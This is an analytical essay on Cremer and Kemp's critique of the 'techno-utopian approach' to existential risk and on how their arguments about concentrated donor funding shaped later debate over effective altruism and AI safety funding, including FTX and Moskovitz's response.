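Cremer and Kemp are more convincing when they point out an inconsistency. Researchers who work on biological risks are often willing to ban dangerous experiments. Ord considers AI the largest risk of the coming century, yet his recommendations favour research into making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp suspect the difference arises because researchers want advanced AI, which is central to the techno-utopian future, while experiments on pathogens are not. Commercial pressure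 could explain the difference equally well. One commenter said that proposals to stop or regulate AI were common in the community, but when somebody asked for public examples, nobody in the thread gave any.

Halstead also thought Cremer and Kemp had been unfair about expected value. They treat it as a flaw in the TUA that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can dominate the calculation. Halstead pointed out that Bostrom and others in his tradition were among the first to publish on this problem and were still trying to solve it. Ignoring very small probabilities has drawbacks too. In most US states, a single vote has less than a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, so by the same rule people shouldn't bother voting.

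### Majorities, experts and assemblies

Several readers disliked the idea that a view should worry us because few people hold it. One wrote that a few centuries ago most people had abhorrent views about women, animals and other races, and asked whether Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill should have kept quiet. The same commenter noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose methods Cremer and Kemp admire, also consists largely of highly educated Western men.

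Cremer and Kemp had said that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view false, so the history of moral error does not rebut their argument. They worry about a small group imposing risks on everyone else. Bentham and Mill could persuade people but could not enact their reforms alone.

On the IPCC, Cremer replied that they had never suggested replacing experts with citizens. Many countries already hold citizens' assemblies on climate change, where randomly chosen people hear from scientists and deliberate, without replacing the IPCC. Another commenter added that the IPCC has hundreds of authors from around the world and works by consensus, and the critic partly backed down.

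Cremer also said that democracy means more than voting for a government every few years. This is true, but her point still leaves majority rule in the proposal. The paper's definition, taken from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, requires equal decision-making power, deliberation and some way of adding up preferences, "such as majority voting". An assembly could therefore listen to the experts and then outvote them. The critic, who had written a doctoral thesis on democracy, expected a global assembly to spend less on AI and engineered viruses. Another reader replied that this is a problem only if the present allocation is correct, which the paper questions.

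The critic also argued that the theoretical results favouring group decisions assume that voters are not systematically biased. In a later comment, Cremer, who posts as CarlaZoeC, told sceptics to engage with Landemore and with Lu Hong and Scott Page, who had spent years on such questions. This advice is fair but does not answer the objection about bias. Cremer and Kemp's claim that democracies make war less likely also needs correcting, because the research they cite concerns wars between democracies. A reader who consulted a review of the evidence found that democracies are barely less prone to war overall, if at all.

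Hudson raised the problem that future people cannot vote or sit in an assembly, which may be the hardest one for Cremer and Kemp. If future people's interests count, even a decision by everyone alive today leaves out most of those affected. Cremer and Kemp can reply that a few philosophers in Oxford have no mandate from future people either. That is a good reason to distrust the philosophers, but it doesn't show that an assembly would look after people who don't exist yet.

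### Torres and the early draft

Some time after the paper came out, Émile Torres disclosed having co-written an earlier version, and a commenter complained that Cremer and Kemp should have said so.

By Cremer's account, Torres and Kemp invited her in December 2020 to work on a very early draft they had written. She found the arguments promising but thought the tone and content needed major rewriting. She wanted to start a discussion inside the movement, while Torres wanted to warn outsiders against it. Torres had also published large parts of the draft as a short book. The three agreed to part ways, and Cremer and Kemp removed Torres's sections and cited the book where they drew on it. Cremer acknowledged that Torres's reputation among effective altruists was one factor in the decision.

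The commenter had described Torres's version as the penultimate one, but Cremer said that the paper had since gone through more than 20 versions and was entirely different. Nobody else can check how much of Torres's version survived without seeing the drafts. This doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound, but it matters for tracing influence, because Torres may have been the first to think of a point that appears both in *Democratising Risk* and in Torres's later work.

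### Where the term went next

The documented borrowing is by Cremer and Kemp from Beard and Torres, whose history of existential risk research applies "techno-utopian" to the field's founding. Cremer and Kemp cited a version of that history in 2021. The word is older than either work, and Cremer and Kemp trace similar techno-utopian ideas to a 1995 essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron on the "Californian Ideology" of Silicon Valley. Beard and Torres also use the word more narrowly, for the field's first wave only.

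Some other criticism resembles Cremer and Kemp's without clearly drawing on it. An essay from CAPAS, a research centre in Heidelberg that studies ideas of the apocalypse, points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition protects "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humans specifically, and concludes that it serves techno-utopian ends. Cremer and Kemp made nearly the same observation, but anyone could arrive at it independently by reading the definition closely.

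In *Effective Altruism*, Mollie Gleiberman goes further and calls the movement a Trojan horse for transhumanism, which she says its leaders and funders are deliberately bringing into the mainstream. Cremer and Kemp describe shared assumptions but don't allege a plan, so only her claim requires evidence of intent. No link has been shown between either work and their paper, so both count as parallel criticism.

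The press usually picks up the word "techno-utopian" through Torres. Farsight, a magazine about the future, and Mindplex, a technology magazine, both use it to explain Torres's label TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. TESCREAL shares only transhumanism and longtermism with the techno-utopian approach (TUA). It leaves out total utilitarianism and covers whole movements, while the TUA is a way of studying existential risk. An effective altruist who buys mosquito nets and never thinks about the far future therefore belongs to a TESCREAL movement but has nothing to do with the TUA.

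## Did she shape later criticism of how AI safety is funded?

A few donors pay for much of the research on existential risk, including AI safety, which tries to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Cremer argues that researchers who depend on these donors hesitate to say anything that might offend them, so the donors hear little disagreement. If the donors have misjudged which risks matter most, nobody corrects them and they go on funding the same mistake. This argument does not depend on whether the techno-utopian approach exists. *The good delusion* quotes Cremer and Kemp's verdict that letting a few wealthy donors direct a field is "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst".

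Such mistakes are easier to miss when the work concerns the far future. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can check whether fewer children catch malaria. But as Cremer wrote in her January 2023 Vox essay, anyone who tries to help people living 300 years from now will never find out if they were wrong, and neither will their donors. Criticism is one of the few safeguards left, so withholding it does more damage. This applies less to AI safety researchers who test existing models, because they can at least see whether a method works on those models.

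The evidence gets weaker with each step of the argument. Kinstler lists at least $66 million in grants from Open Philanthropy to five of the movement's organisations since 2017. Many people she interviewed wanted to stay anonymous because they feared losing funding or jobs, though a spokesman for the Centre for Effective Altruism denied that the community would retaliate. The fear is real, but there is less evidence that funders punish critics. Neither Cremer's essay nor her list of reforms names an AI safety grant that went wrong because critics kept quiet.

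### The reforms she took to MacAskill

When Cremer met MacAskill in February 2022, she proposed a list of reforms. Her document *EA Structural Reforms*, which she wrote for funders who had offered to pay for critical work, appears to be that list or a version of it. She was "pretty sure" about some of the ideas and wanted the movement to hire someone full-time to work out how to implement them:

- Give whistleblowers in the movement's organisations legal, financial and social support.
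- List each institution's funders on its website, and report grantmakers' conflicts of interest in detail.
- Halve each institution's reliance on the movement's own funders within five years, so that it has to convince outsiders that its work is good.
- Make funding decisions collectively within five years, starting with small pots of money in a safe cause area.
- Replace on-stage interviews with leaders by debates, and invite academics who disagree with the movement to give central talks.
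- Explain who gets into conferences and why, and be more open about the leaders' private coordination forum.
- Let members vote each year on their biggest worries about the central organisations, one of which would promise beforehand to address the top few.

Under collective funding, participants would first collect and weigh arguments in public, then vote, with the votes of subject experts counting for more. Depending on the decision, the voters might be experts and a random sample of members, or a much larger group that could include outsiders. In a parallel experiment, randomly chosen members would review the decisions of an existing grant committee.

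Cremer was less sure about the other ideas, which she thought deserved research. They included giving good journalists full access to the movement's institutions, hiring more outsiders, and taking funding and hiring decisions away from directors. She also suggested a "counter foundation" to investigate effective altruism and other philanthropy, with a guaranteed minimum budget that would rise with the movement's grants. She was also less sure about an internal red team, the proposal closest to the criticism contest held later that year.

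Cremer says MacAskill told her that the movement's leaders held quite diverse opinions. Kinstler reports that he seemed to find the existing ways of raising and distributing money rigorous enough. MacAskill disputed this and told Kinstler that he favoured "increasing donor diversity". He could have meant this and still opposed Cremer's plan, since adding donors does not require any of them to give up control. Cremer then emailed him and his team at the Forethought Foundation, which promotes research on global risks and priorities, with a list of steps for testing decentralised grantmaking. She says the email had no effect.

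### FTX and the Vox essay

In May 2022 Cremer said on a podcast that effective altruism had a "great hunger for and blindness to power". That November, Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy after lending billions of dollars of customers' money to his trading firm, Alameda Research. The FTX Future Fund had given the movement over $130 million that year, and many of its grantees would not get the money they had been promised. MacAskill and the rest of the fund's team resigned.

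Kinstler's article came out within days, with Cremer as its main character. It helped that she had her own story about Alameda. In 2018 a senior effective altruist had encouraged her to trade cryptocurrency for the movement, and she had spent a day interviewing with Bankman-Fried's team before deciding against it. People joked online that her warnings had "aged like fine wine". Others said the warnings had been too vague to count as predictions, and Cremer agreed.

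FTX's collapse showed the danger of relying on one donor, but it is weak evidence for the rest of Cremer's argument. A movement can lose a donor to fraud even if its researchers speak freely, and the bankruptcy is not evidence about whether AI is a bigger risk than climate change. The policy professor Calum Carmichael (2023) opens *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* with sven_rone's warning that attacks on Bankman-Fried's image could also damage the movement's image.

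In her Vox essay, Cremer argued that protecting whistleblowers and putting grants under democratic control would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Bankman-Fried. This seems doubtful. FTX collapsed nine months after she met MacAskill, and her main funding reforms had five-year deadlines. Her whistleblower scheme covered members of the movement's organisations, while the people who knew what had happened to customers' money worked for Bankman-Fried. Democratic grantmaking affects who receives money rather than who provides it. Given enough time, halving the institutions' reliance on the movement's funders would have done more to limit the damage.

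Many critics saw the scandal as a consequence of longtermism. Kinstler quotes David Morris, who wrote on the news site CoinDesk that longtermism could read like an excuse for cutting corners. But Cremer thought neither longtermism nor utilitarianism was the root of the problem. She blamed effective altruists for failing to build institutions in which they "could be wrong safely", rather than for misjudging Bankman-Fried. Such institutions would have outside audits, transparency reports and trials of big ideas before anyone expanded them.

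Her remedy was to use the movement to test methods of collective decision-making. Student groups could hold online deliberations about global risks and test how language models affect the debates. Think tanks could run citizens' assemblies on the risks of automation. Open Philanthropy would fund a new organisation to compare the results and share the data with researchers, and could use its own grants to test different ways of distributing money. The economist Glen Weyl publicly praised the Vox essay and thanked Cremer for "pioneering a more productive direction". He had helped to develop quadratic voting, one of the methods on her earlier list.

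The essay also described a scoring scheme called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". In 2019 someone leaked Cremer a draft of the scheme from the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose staff were to use it to score people at conferences. The scores would help them find people likely to become highly dedicated to the movement, and the centre would share the list with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Candidates would earn points for intelligence only if their IQ was above 120, and would lose points for an IQ of 100. People who worked on poverty or climate change scored low, while those who worked on AI or for the movement's own organisations scored highest. The scheme's instigator told Cremer that the centre had discarded it and agreed that the community should hear about it, but she says the community never did.

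Milan Griffes (2023) posted a link to *How effective altruists ignored risk* on the movement's forum, where a reader asked the centre who had been in charge at the time and what information it now collected. The centre did not reply in the thread. Another reader compared PELTIV to the contact databases that companies and charities use to find promising donors. That comparison reasonably explains most of PELTIV, though the first reader doubted that such databases usually include people's IQ. The PELTIV draft supports Cremer's claim that AI work had gained status in the movement, but it was a discarded table for conference guests and does not show who received grants.

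Jan Kulveit objected in the same thread that investors such as Sequoia Capital, with far more expertise and a lot of money at stake, had also missed the problems at FTX. He thought it odd to expect charity workers to do better. Griffes replied that investors had been rushing to close deals, while leading effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried and known his staff for years. At least for ordinary members, whom Cremer had described laughing about a crypto crash at Halloween, Kulveit's objection is a good answer to her charge that the movement chose ignorance. But it doesn't answer her main complaint, because people who can't spot fraud have even more reason not to depend on one rich donor.

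### "Doing EA Better"

The clearest documented influence of Cremer's ideas about funding is on "Doing EA Better", a critique of over 20,000 words that appeared in January 2023, shortly before her essay. It was written by about ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk. They used the term "techno-utopian approach", quoted her 2020 post, recommended her plan for funding decisions and marked the reforms they had taken from her list. However, they said that each of them had reached most of the criticisms independently, and that most of the text was written before FTX collapsed. Cremer therefore clearly influenced the reforms they proposed, but it is harder to tell how much she influenced their criticisms.

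They distinguished between shallow critiques, which use the movement's own language to suggest small technical changes, and deep ones, which question its basic methods, politics or prominent figures. In their view, the movement welcomed shallow critiques but resisted deep ones, largely because researchers depended on so few funders. They believed funders who promised to welcome criticism, but thought a promise was not enough when applicants could see whose projects got money.

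They also applied the argument to AI. Open Philanthropy's spending on global catastrophes went mostly to AI and engineered pandemics, and they noted that AI was the threat most likely to interest people who had made their fortunes in computing. To show how close funders and researchers were, they cited Luke Muehlhauser, who left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, for Open Philanthropy in 2015. Less than two years later, Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000, the first part of more than $14 million. They did not accuse him of wrongdoing. Since nobody can reliably estimate such risks, they wanted funders to spread their money across more approaches, perhaps by choosing at random among applications that passed a basic check.

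John Halstead, who had also criticised *Democratising Risk*, replied that the movement was unusually open to criticism. He had argued that it had spent most of its money badly, and it had rewarded him for this. He asked which critics, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered serious personal consequences, and later added that he had seen no evidence that those two had been treated as they described. The anonymous writers answered that fear stops people from publishing, so there would be few examples. That may be true, but it makes their claim hard to test, because there would also be few examples if the movement tolerated criticism.

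Halstead also doubted that the movement's priorities served its donors. Most technology billionaires gave to other causes, and many effective altruists wanted AI to advance more slowly, which would hurt AI investors. The writers replied that donors could have a subtler influence because much of the movement shared the culture of the San Francisco technology industry. This seems more plausible than a direct financial motive, though it means finding more donors in the same industry would not solve the problem.

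### Who should control the money?

*The EA community does not own its donors' money* (2023), a forum post published that same month, traced the idea of collective funding to Cremer and rejected it. The post argued that Open Philanthropy's money belonged to its donors, who were not obliged to hand over control because they took advice from effective altruists. Organisations could refuse donations until the donors gave in, but the writer argued that this would put their employees' jobs at risk and scare off new donors. The writer also trusted Open Philanthropy's leaders to make better decisions than a random group of members. As a compromise, the writer suggested giving the community more say over EA Funds, which was already more of a community project.

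One commenter on *The EA community does not own its donors' money* called the title's claim "pretty inaccurate" and argued that donors could not take all the credit for the money, because the people who work for the movement had contributed too. But even if those workers deserve a share, somebody still has to decide who can vote on it.

A more important reply came from a commenter whom others called Dustin and who mentioned "my co-founder from Asana". This was evidently Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy was giving away. He wrote that he had "seriously considered" Cremer's proposal and would have liked to share the responsibility. He had consulted his co-founder Justin Rosenstein, whose new organisation favoured choosing decision-makers by lottery, but they could not find a good way to define the electorate. With so much money at stake, outsiders could join just to vote, and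 membership fees would not stop them. Moskovitz also thought members would choose popular causes such as climate change over neglected ones.

Moskovitz's comment is strong evidence of Cremer's reach, since the movement's largest donor had considered her idea and explained why he rejected it. His objection is strong against letting members control billions of dollars, but weaker against her first step. An organiser with a small budget could draw names from last year's conference guests, and nobody would gain much by infiltrating the group. One forum reader suggested letting members vote on grants that Open Philanthropy considered borderline.

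Another difficulty is that if effective altruists think as much alike as Cremer herself argued in 2020, a random sample of them may repeat the donors' mistakes about AI. People who don't depend on grants might speak more freely. Cremer did want outsiders to take part in some decisions, but her list relied mainly on members, whereas *Democratising Risk* had called for citizens' assemblies. As another commenter pointed out, the Kenyans who receive bed nets have a better claim to decide how to distribute them than effective altruists do.

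Some changes followed. In June 2023 MacAskill published an account of how the movement made decisions that named 17 senior figures, including himself, and described the leaders' coordination forum. Cremer had asked for more openness about both 16 months earlier, but after FTX many other people wanted it too. Her funding targets were harder to meet. In December 2024, almost three years into her five-year period, the title of another forum post called it nearly impossible for the movement's larger organisations to diversify their funding in the short to medium term.

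### Academic criticism and new donors

Outside the movement, there is much less sign that critics of AI safety funding were following Cremer. In October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, MIT Technology Review connected the movement's style of giving to newly rich people in Silicon Valley who wanted to apply their business methods to philanthropy. In Radical Philosophy, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) described how the movement's spending grew to over $400 million a year while some of its leaders turned to longtermism. Both works discuss some of the same issues as Cremer, but anyone who followed the movement could see where its money came from without reading her.

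The most detailed academic account is *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* by Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025). They compare effective altruism's work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and argue that the movement's funders try to reshape whole fields of expertise. This is close to Cremer and Kemp's complaint that donors dictate how a field develops. But the research on AI safety grew out of 46 interviews conducted between 2016 and 2021, mostly before *Democratising Risk* came out, and the criticism of philanthropy it builds on goes back to at least 2015. Unlike Cremer, they treat the shift from poverty to AI as a sign that effective altruists disagree about what philanthropy is for, not as a flaw in how the movement reasons.

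Taillandier and her co-authors also refer to a 2024 paper in which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres criticise the ideas behind the race to build advanced AI. Cremer's influence on that paper is especially hard to trace because Torres contributed to the early draft of *Democratising Risk*. Like Gleiberman's attack on the movement's funders, these academic works are best treated as criticism parallel to Cremer's.

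The donors may soon change. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, jenn (December 2025) reported that many people in the AI industry knew about effective altruism and intended to donate to its causes. Much of this money could come from employees of the AI company Anthropic, if a stock market listing or similar event let them sell their shares.

More donors would weaken Cremer's argument, because a critic who offended one could apply to another. But if most of the new donors worked for the same company, they would probably have similar views about AI, and a fall in the company's value would hurt them all at once. AI safety researchers would also depend on people whose wealth came from AI, and might hesitate to call for stopping its development.
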